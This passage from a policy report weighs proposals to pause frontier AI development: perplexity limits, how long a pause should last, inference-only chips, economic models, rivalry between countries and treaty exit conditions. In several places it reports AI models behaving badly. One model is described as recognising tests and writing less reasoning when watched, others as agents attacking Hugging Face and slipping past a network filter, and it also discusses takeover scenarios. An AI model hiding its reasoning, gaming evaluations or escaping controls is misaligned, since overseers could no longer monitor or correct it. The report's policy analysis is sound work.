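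The differences look tiny because they are averages over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore wants the first common limit to hold until developers have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour).

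His argument draws on all three kinds of forecast. He extrapolates the trend in perplexity, treats the abilities that will come with it as unpredictable, and fears a sudden gain if AI starts to discover better training methods. He thinks an "avalanche" of such discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027, faster than safety research could keep up with. (He attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and extra compute, with AI contributing a smaller part.)

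Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it throughout a training run and stop as the model nears the limit, without waiting for a separate round of tests. It also captures improvements in algorithms, which a compute cap misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered it much better than compute alone for this reason (reaction collected in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

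Perplexity, however, measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from reasoning and later stages of training. METR's time horizon doubled nearly six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score might have allowed almost all of that increase. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements too, but the proposal would then have to rely heavily on them.

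Comparing companies is also difficult. Microsoft's head of AI objected that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Regulators could correct for this by measuring error per character instead of per token. They would still need a common test text that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI's private code can't serve that purpose.

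Some text is inherently unpredictable, so there is also a floor below which no model's error can fall, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. Successive limits would therefore have to be closer together, but nobody can say how much closer.

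The hardest problem is choosing the first limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance. If he expects new dangers at 0.70, the limit should take effect before models reach that point. OpenAI's models have already reached 0.76, which leaves little room for negotiation, and he doesn't propose a specific limit.

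On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted much of this plan as company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether overseers can reliably tell what a model is doing (monitorability), because more capable models have become harder to monitor. This is sensible, since a company must be able to monitor its models to tell whether its other safeguards work.

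OpenAI also wants limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence becomes, even a perfectly aligned one, because people may not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They would need a measure other than perplexity, which doesn't compare models with people.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested capping the yearly growth of AI capability and having an international authority inspect projects above some threshold. The 2026 proposal adds a candidate measure and a condition for going further. It also responds to the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If someone could check rivals' scores, a shared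 limit would mean that a company no longer had to choose between stopping alone and going ahead.

### Should anyone wait for a warning shot?

A warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough that people can still respond. In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 treaty proposal for a compute cap, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would survive to learn from a failure with superhuman AI supports the same conclusion.

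The argument for relying on observed failures is that they supply evidence that forecasts lack. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. One incident exposed a gap in the network filter that no extrapolation of time horizons would have revealed. Failures also persuade people. No laboratory paused in response to the open letter of 2023, but within five months of the Hugging Face incident, two leading companies had stopped some of their work, and both their chief executives were calling for slower development.

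The strength of this argument depends on how often a serious failure would be catastrophic. If one in a hundred would be, there is a 97% chance that the next three failures will all be warnings rather than catastrophes. If one in ten would be, the chance is 73%. The record of 2026 suggests that the proportion has been low so far, but it comes from models that people could still shut down. The proportion probably rises with capability, which would make it more dangerous to wait for each new warning. A model that could hide its failures might give no warning.

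Waiting for another warning is also useful only if it would change a decision that earlier warnings didn't. Condon reported that after the September incidents, President Trump still told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Companies responded to each failure by fixing the weaknesses it revealed, and OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Learning from failures in this way is reasonable for software flaws but much riskier when the damage can't be repaired, and incidents so far provide little evidence about how many irreparable failures to expect.

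A warning also has to come early enough to leave time to arrange a stop. OpenAI stopped its own training within days of discovering a problem, but an international stop would probably take much longer to arrange.

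## How long a pause should last: cost-benefit models and the work to be done in the time

OpenAI could end its September pause after 11 days because it knew what it had to repair and could use its own agents to test the repair. Nobody knows as clearly what remains to be done before superintelligence would be safe to build. Anyone who proposes a length for a longer pause is therefore forecasting how hard alignment is and how fast people or AI systems can work on it. Errors in those forecasts could make the proposed length wrong by decades, even if the forecast of AI capabilities is perfect.

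### From one year to several decades

Amodei asks for the least time, an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels. Training would continue throughout, so researchers would have steadily better models to study.

Lifland thinks it will take "many years of slowdown" to make the risk very small. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI. Part of his disagreement with Amodei is about how far the risk must fall, since a year of research might halve a large risk and still leave it far too large. But Amodei also writes, in his second essay, that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says much less than Lifland about needing other countries to slow down too.

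MIRI's researchers expect the longest pause. Barnett and Scher think the research needed before development can safely resume could take decades, and under MIRI's draft agreement, developers would have roughly their current models during that time.

The October 2026 proposal for a ten-year stop instead bases its number on an estimate of how long governments could keep a pause going. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, three of the researchers behind the proposal (William Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday) write that a pause could continue for "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their article doesn't estimate how long alignment will take, and it leaves the decision to pause to policymakers.

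| Proposal | Length | Assumed difficulty of alignment | Assumed progress in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | One or two extra years | A year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk | Training continues, more slowly |
| Hardwired pause | Ten years or more | No estimate in the article | No frontier training, but algorithms improve |
| Lifland | Many years, including five of full pause in Plan A | More than a year or two from high confidence | Capability stops during the pause, while compute grows |
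| Barnett and Scher | Possibly decades | Possibly decades of research | No frontier training, and limits on research |

These lengths don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's year or two is a delay in the arrival of dangerous AI, and a company may have to stop an activity for much longer than that to produce such a delay. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. (He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.)

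### The hardwired pause

Fithian and his colleagues propose implementing a pause by changing which chips are made. Today's data centres mostly use chips that can both train models and run them. Manufacturers would stop making these "training-capable" chips and instead make inference-only chips, which can run models but not train them.

Training requires a chip to calculate and store new values for a model's parameters billions of times, whereas inference leaves them fixed. An inference-only chip restricts some of the operations that training needs. In the strictest version, described in Mint, the manufacturer builds the design and parameters of one approved model into the circuits, so the chip can't run anything else. Such chips exist, but few people want to buy them because better models soon make them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback. It would also prevent AI systems from training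 their successors on these chips, as Holliday told Nautilus.

The plan relies on there being very few companies that can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Existing chips would be harder to control, because governments would have to register them and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian thinks governments could find most of these chips through sales and tax records, since a business that buys $10 million of equipment normally claims it against tax.

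The researchers want a stop that is "temporary but durable", in Holliday's words. As inference-only chips became available, governments would phase out training chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. A country that later wanted to resume training would first have to rebuild its stock, which takes time and is hard to hide, whereas a company that has only promised not to train can break its promise overnight. The main reason to prefer a stop that is slow to reverse is that a rival could respond before losing much ground, which makes it easier for two governments that distrust each other to agree.

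But slow reversal also delays a restart that everyone wants. If researchers solved alignment in the third year, chipmakers would still have to resume production of training-capable chips before anyone could use the solution at full scale. The plan allows for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These would help alignment research, but if a preserve had enough chips to test a frontier-scale solution, a government that seized it could restart the race.

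Whether a pause could last ten years depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. GPT-6 Astra probably took about five months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, a developer violating the pause could repeat that run in the same time on about 400 chips after five years, and on two chips after ten. If efficiency rose by 50% a year, the run would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than they do today, because researchers would have fewer chips to test ideas on. Even so, a ten-year pause seems realistic only if progress slows a great deal or governments retire nearly all of the old chips.

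### "Pause to do what?"

Amodei believes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

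Amodei is right that some failures can only be studied in capable models. Nobody could have used GPT-4 to study how hundreds of agents come to coordinate a cyberattack. But research on weak models has also been useful. In October 2023 Anthropic's own researchers published a method for finding meaningful features inside a tiny one-layer language model, and by May 2024 they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Some of the work a pause allows doesn't require experiments on models. Governments could have spent 2023 building the tools to verify an agreement, which they still lack.

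Another weakness in Amodei's argument is that the next generation of models will always be more informative than the current one. If the bacteria comparison justified waiting in 2023, someone could use it in 2026 to justify waiting until 2028. Amodei needs to explain why today's models are informative enough, and the best available reason is that they already misbehave in ways that resemble the feared disasters.

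In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that pausing AI development right away would make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He was replying to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had quoted his description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Sanders had called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a later pause to make sure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a halt.

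The warning about infrastructure applies to a pause that lets chip production continue, and a hardwired pause would largely avoid the problem. Patel's better point is that if the most useful safety work needs AIs that are close to starting an intelligence explosion, pausing earlier, at a lower capability level, uses up political support and the lead over rivals on less useful work.

However, his plan requires people to recognise that point before AI passes it, and they might have little time to do so. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan uses an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes about three months and carries three quarters of the total risk. Patel's pause would have to start around the beginning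 of those three months. Anyone who thinks the danger level is unknown can't rely on the pause starting then.

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention* (June 2026), Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, asked Anthropic what alignment research had to achieve, and how well people had to understand the inside of a model, before training could resume. He thought that without such conditions a pause only defers the problem.

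Lifland and his colleagues can answer Patel without solving alignment first. In the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States, a pause is a stopgap until the government has set up rules under which training can resume. Lifland would also use the time to negotiate with China. People can do both now, regardless of how much they can learn from today's models. These tasks justify a pause of months or a few years, but a halt lasting decades needs an answer about alignment itself.

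### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Estimates of the work differ so much mainly because some people expect AI to do most of it. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are too few and too slow, but he adds that the amount of time the AIs have still matters. Lifland calls AI companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous" and thinks the work will take many years even with that help.

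How long alignment takes depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do. As a rough calculation, suppose it would take people 30 years, the least that Yudkowsky thought reasonable in 2023, and AI can do some share of the work almost instantly. If that share is 50%, the remaining work takes 15 years. At 90% it takes three years, and at 95% a year and a half. It takes 20 years or more only if AI does no more than a third of the work. Amodei and MIRI's researchers could therefore agree on how long alignment would take people alone and still differ by decades on how long it would take with AI, because they disagree about how much of the work AI can do.

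The last tenth of the work probably includes choosing what to investigate and checking whether the results are right, which are the hardest parts to automate. METR's staff judged that none of the AI evaluations models designed for them were useful, which suggests that the automated share is still well below 90%. That share may rise quickly, since agents have been improving fast at tasks whose results a program can check. But a program may not be able to check whether an argument that a superintelligence is safe is convincing.

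People would also have to trust the AI researcher. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. If people can't tell whether a model is safe, they have to check its alignment research closely, and the research can go only as fast as they can check it.

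This matters for when to pause as well as for how long. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, describes the case for waiting until AI reaches human level, which is that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and will help with safety research once it gets there. He wants a pause as soon as possible and argues that a later one would be harder to achieve.

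*The Closing Window* (2026) supports Dickens on enforcement. Like MIRI's draft, its proposed regime would leave existing models in use. If developers created catastrophically dangerous models, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips ran only approved models. They would have to find and monitor even small clusters that could run a dangerous model. So a later pause might need less time for research but be much harder to sustain.

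### What economic models imply about delay

Economists have studied the trade-off between the benefits of advanced technology and the risk of extinction. Charles Jones's 2024 paper, "The AI Dilemma", starts with a simple case in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how long to use it before switching it off for good.

In Jones's model, people should use AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk that AI kills everyone. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, that threshold is 10. Jones starts from a value of about six. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the value rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years, by which time the chance that AI has killed everyone is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%. But if wellbeing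 approaches a ceiling as people get richer, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of roughly 4%.

The result of Jones's basic model depends mostly on how much people gain from becoming much richer. Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI would extend their lives, because both the gain and the possible loss would then be years of life. In the basic model, the annual risk is fixed and nobody learns to reduce it, so the model can help people decide whether AI is worth its risk but gives no reason to pause and then resume. Amodei rejects the assumption of fixed risk, comparing it to rolling dice with a set chance of disaster.

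In "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argued that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and sooner become rich enough to give up some consumption for safety. This conclusion seems to count against any delay.

The first of these reasons applies to dangers that come from having a technology. For example, if a stage carries a 1% risk each year, spending five years there instead of ten roughly halves the total risk. If the danger comes from training a new model whose properties nobody knows, waiting before the next run doesn't increase it. A pause at today's level is a good idea if today's models are fairly safe and the next ones may not be. It is a much worse idea if today's models are already dangerous, or if a pause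 would leave people exposed to other disasters that better AI could prevent.

Nick Bostrom made the most direct case against long delays in a 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence. He counted only people alive now, who will all eventually die without a great advance in medicine, and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He found that, on this basis, people should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe. Under many assumptions, his best strategy was to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which is close to Patel's view.

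The basic condition for extending a pause by one more year is

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss at stake > benefits forgone

Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption about AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, another year of delay saves lives on balance as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

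*Agreements Have a Clock* gives illustrative numbers for how a pause reduces the probability of catastrophe. Without pacing, the probability is 75%, and each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to 36% of what it was. If the world pauses for *n* years before the 18-month period begins, and nothing goes wrong during the pause, the probability becomes 1 − exp(−1.39 × 0.36^*n*).

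| Years of pause | Probability of catastrophe | Fall due to the last year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | |
| 1 | 39% | 36 |
| 2 | 16% | 23 |
| 3 | 6% | 10 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.5 |

On these numbers, the pause should last five years. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, it should last 28 years, with a 7% risk remaining at the end. Someone who also cares about future generations, and counts the loss as 100 times greater, should favor a pause of 10 years at the faster rate of research and 73 years at the slower rate.

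Making safety research ten times slower lengthens the best pause more than making the loss 100 times greater. So people who disagree about how long to pause may share the same values and fear of AI, and differ only in how quickly they expect researchers to learn.

The real rate of learning is unknown and probably isn't constant. If the models stay frozen, researchers may do the most informative experiments in the first year or two and learn less after that. The later years of a long pause would then be worth less than the calculation implies, unless somebody finds a new approach to alignment.

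The benefits lost to a pause are also uncertain. In response to Sanders, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that a pause would let cyberattackers catch up with defenders' technology. That is a serious drawback if attackers can keep developing better models, but if the pause stops them too, defenders can use the time to repair old software with the models they already have.

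### How far rivals limit a pause

A country that pauses alone can keep pausing only until its nearest rival catches up, unless it is willing to lose its lead. The same is true of companies, which have even less time. As Rodriguez points out, each week that one company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

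A country with a six-month lead may be able to pause for longer than six months. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The rival initially gets 81% of its progress from learning what the leader has already done, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to learn. But if the rival has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which suggests the United States has more time than that. The paper's numbers come from an invented scenario, though, so they are weak evidence about the actual lead.

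A developer that slows down alone can also increase the danger for everyone. Gan modelled a rule much like Amodei's waiting period and found that, if the rival keeps racing, the rule lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. The rule delays the leader most near the end of the race, so the rival can catch up when both have very capable systems. A rule that reserved some compute for uses other than capability research would spread the delay more evenly.

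Even 12 months is only the low end of what Amodei hopes for, and far less than the other proposals require. Lifland accepts that the American lead is far too short, but he would have the United States pause anyway and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

This plan avoids the limit because the first pause has to last only as long as the negotiation. It depends on a political forecast that China will respond to American restraint by agreeing to stop. If China delays the talks while its companies catch up, the United States will have lost much of its lead and gained only a few months of safety research. A short deadline for the talks would limit that loss. Barnett and Scher mention alternatives that would risk less, such as having all countries pause at once or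 getting other countries to halt before the United States does. But these first require an agreement or pressure on other countries, and American companies would keep advancing in the meantime.

Once both countries have paused, the pause can last only as long as each can trust the other. In Gan's main example, an agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months. After that, the monitoring needed to prevent a secret restart would cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to about 26 months, and halving the price of monitoring extends it to 32, which is still well short of the 60 months that Plan A's pause is supposed to last. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never reach an agreement.

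The time runs out in this example because both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. Under a hardwired pause, the number of training-capable chips would instead fall each year, but better algorithms would still help anyone who cheated. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, governments would have to retire two thirds of the remaining training chips annually to keep the time needed for a secret restart from shrinking.

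## Who decides that a pause ends: expert consensus, public consent and treaty precedents

Gan's agreement ends when one country finds that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, whether or not anybody has learned to build superintelligence safely. Most people who propose a pause want it to end because the danger has passed, so they need a way to tell whether it has and somebody with the authority to decide.

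### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories, along with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

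The Statement doesn't forecast when superintelligence will arrive. Its preamble says only that many leading companies aim to build it in the coming decade. The signatories don't need a date because the prohibition covers only superintelligence, so if that is fifty years away, the rule will hardly affect anyone for decades. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz argues that many of the Statement's critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years, so they should expect the prohibition to barely slow AI development in that time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

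Enforcing the prohibition requires a forecast, because developers can't be sure before a training run how capable the model will be. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. Someone would have to estimate that chance for every large training run and decide what counts as substantial. A regulator who trusts trends to predict capabilities could allow many runs, but one who thinks some jumps in capability can't be predicted couldn't rule out superintelligence from any frontier run, and the prohibition would become an immediate halt.

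The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement describes AI that outperforms all humans at *most* such tasks. Since AI improves unevenly, a system could meet the second definition years before the first.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected mainly to the conditions for lifting the prohibition. According to Mowshowitz, Ball would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could proceed under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters included the conditions to win over people like Ball.

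Ball's objection has merit because, unlike a permanent ban, a ban with this lifting condition requires evidence that superintelligence is safe, yet it forbids building the system that would supply that evidence. Mowshowitz replies that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is more realistic, but scientists would still have to judge a superintelligence from experiments on much weaker models. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Many have won broad acceptance after years of use, but it is hard to think of one that had it before anyone built the first example.

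### How far experts agree

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It varied the wording of its question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and assigned the versions at random, according to *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. A version that asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI got 10%, while the version that covered any AI-caused catastrophe got 5%. The broader category includes the narrower one and so can't be less likely, which means the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

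In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If "broad consensus" meant that nine in ten researchers put the risk below 10%, which is a very lax standard of safety, the survey fell short of it, because at most 62% put it that low. But the survey asked about advanced AI in general, while the Statement's condition concerns how people would eventually build superintelligence. Researchers might agree much faster if somebody found a convincing alignment method.

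Estimates also depend on whom one asks.

| Who answered | Year | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with very accurate past forecasts) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on AI and other extinction risks | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10% |
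| 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The last figure is 66 times the first, partly because it covers a broader event and partly because people who attend such summits tend to be worried already. The first two rows come from a forecasting tournament, where individual answers varied even more widely. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

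Discussion hasn't closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, later brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If ending a pause requires expert consensus, the decision could therefore depend almost entirely on who chooses the experts.

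Someone may put the risk at only 0.1% because they doubt that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone this century, not because they think such an AI would be safe. If they learned that superintelligence was two years away, their estimate might rise sharply. A council of experts should therefore judge the risk on the assumption that developers are about to build superintelligence.

The institute's current panel, which includes AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters, mostly forecasts progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. About half the variation would therefore remain even if the experts agreed completely. Similarly, scientists could all agree that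 the risk is about 10%, which would be a broad consensus on safety but no reason to lift the prohibition.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive. For these forecasts, AGI meant AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

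Questions about what a panel will conclude are easy to misread. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* concerns an earlier round, in which experts predicted what share of the panel would say that AI progress by 2030 had most closely matched a given scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected. The two can differ greatly. If every expert is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid, the average answer is 23%, but there is no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Anyone who writes a consensus condition into law will need to distinguish carefully between the danger itself and what experts will say about it.

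Expert opinion also changes quickly and depends on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. The same 2023 respondents gave a date of 2116 for machines being able to do every *occupation*, 69 years later, although the two questions sound almost the same. If opinion on safety is as volatile, a single survey shouldn't be enough to end a pause. The wording and the choice of experts should stay fixed, and the result should hold for several consecutive years.

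### What would count as public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because people who didn't choose the status quo may have been undecided, or may have wanted fast development with some rules.

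These figures show support for a prohibition, whereas the lifting condition would need a later poll on whether to go ahead. If the 64% meant what they answered, scientific agreement would remove their objection, and the second condition would largely follow from the first. But they might change their minds once superintelligence was a real prospect and they could see how it would affect their jobs.

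Wording affects the answers here as well. In 2023 Jamie Elsey and David Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. The polling company YouGov had found between 58% and 61% in favour using other wordings, and Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral question might explain the difference. In a January 2025 poll in Britain, 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, but the question did not mention a later scientific consensus. Support was above half in every case, but if "strong" buy-in meant 60%, the wording could determine whether a poll met the condition.

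The Statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. Polling is sparse outside a few countries, though everyone would bear the risk of extinction. If a majority in every country had to agree, any one country could keep the prohibition in force worldwide. If only American opinion counted, people elsewhere would have no say. Votes in national legislatures would be easier to verify than polls, but companies that want to resume development would lobby legislators heavily.

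### Finke's criteria for ending an agreement

People who draft restrictions on AI have paid little attention to how the restrictions would end. Finke (2026) tries to address this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, and that some countries outside the agreement have a weaker but still significant ability to develop frontier AI. The signatories can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. He calls any condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and expects the cap to rise gradually in a series of steps.

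Finke judges conditions for ending a pause by four criteria. An accurate condition is met when the risks have really fallen, and not before, even if companies try to satisfy only its letter or opponents try to prolong the pause. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves each country a plausible way out when its assessment changes, which makes countries more willing to join and less tempted to cheat. The fourth criterion is precedent, because countries will trust a condition more if it has worked in earlier agreements. If governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, he thinks accuracy should count most, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

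He grades seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
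| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's resilience to harm. These grades are one researcher's judgement, and not all of them are firm. (Finke's text grades the precedent for an agreement with no condition as low, while his table has it as medium.)

The ranking of the criteria matters as much as the grades. Suppose high counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0. If all four criteria have equal weight, the fixed time limit comes first among the six fully graded conditions, with 5 points to preparedness's 4. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 13 points, and the time limit, with 9, also falls behind the absence of incidents. Diplomats who wanted a familiar condition that is easy to check would choose the time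 limit, while people mainly worried about catastrophe would choose preparedness.

Preparedness is the hardest condition to write down. A council of experts could estimate the probability of catastrophe with and without the agreement, and recommend ending it if the agreement no longer made much difference. (Finke instead suggests ending the agreement if it makes catastrophe much less likely, which must be a slip.) But countries might disagree with the council about which risks matter, or about how much risk to accept. A narrower task would be to judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems.

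Finke therefore recommends agreeing on the cap first and on the conditions for raising it later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the countries couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If extraordinary events justified it, a country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice.

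The five years are therefore an estimate of how long it might take to agree on what safety means, not how long it will take to achieve it. That is a modest and sensible basis for a number, but it makes it important what happens if countries can't agree. The pause ends unless they agree to extend it, so a country that wants to resume frontier training only has to reject every proposal and wait. The Statement instead puts the burden of securing agreement on those who want to build.

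A fixed cap would also weaken in the meantime, as Finke acknowledges. If efficiency tripled each year, then after five years a training run at the cap would match one that used 243 times as much compute when the cap was set. The organisation would probably have to decide how fast to lower the cap long before it decided when to raise it.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because that is the shortest time in which anybody has built a frontier data centre. If an outsider bought enough chips to match the signatories and began building, the signatories could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. It would also give the remaining countries little time to respond if a country withdrew for worse reasons, since that country would already have the data centres it used to run existing models.

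### How earlier treaties ended

Finke looked for precedents in eight cases on nuclear, biological and naval arms, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of these agreements sets conditions for ending completely once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave before then.

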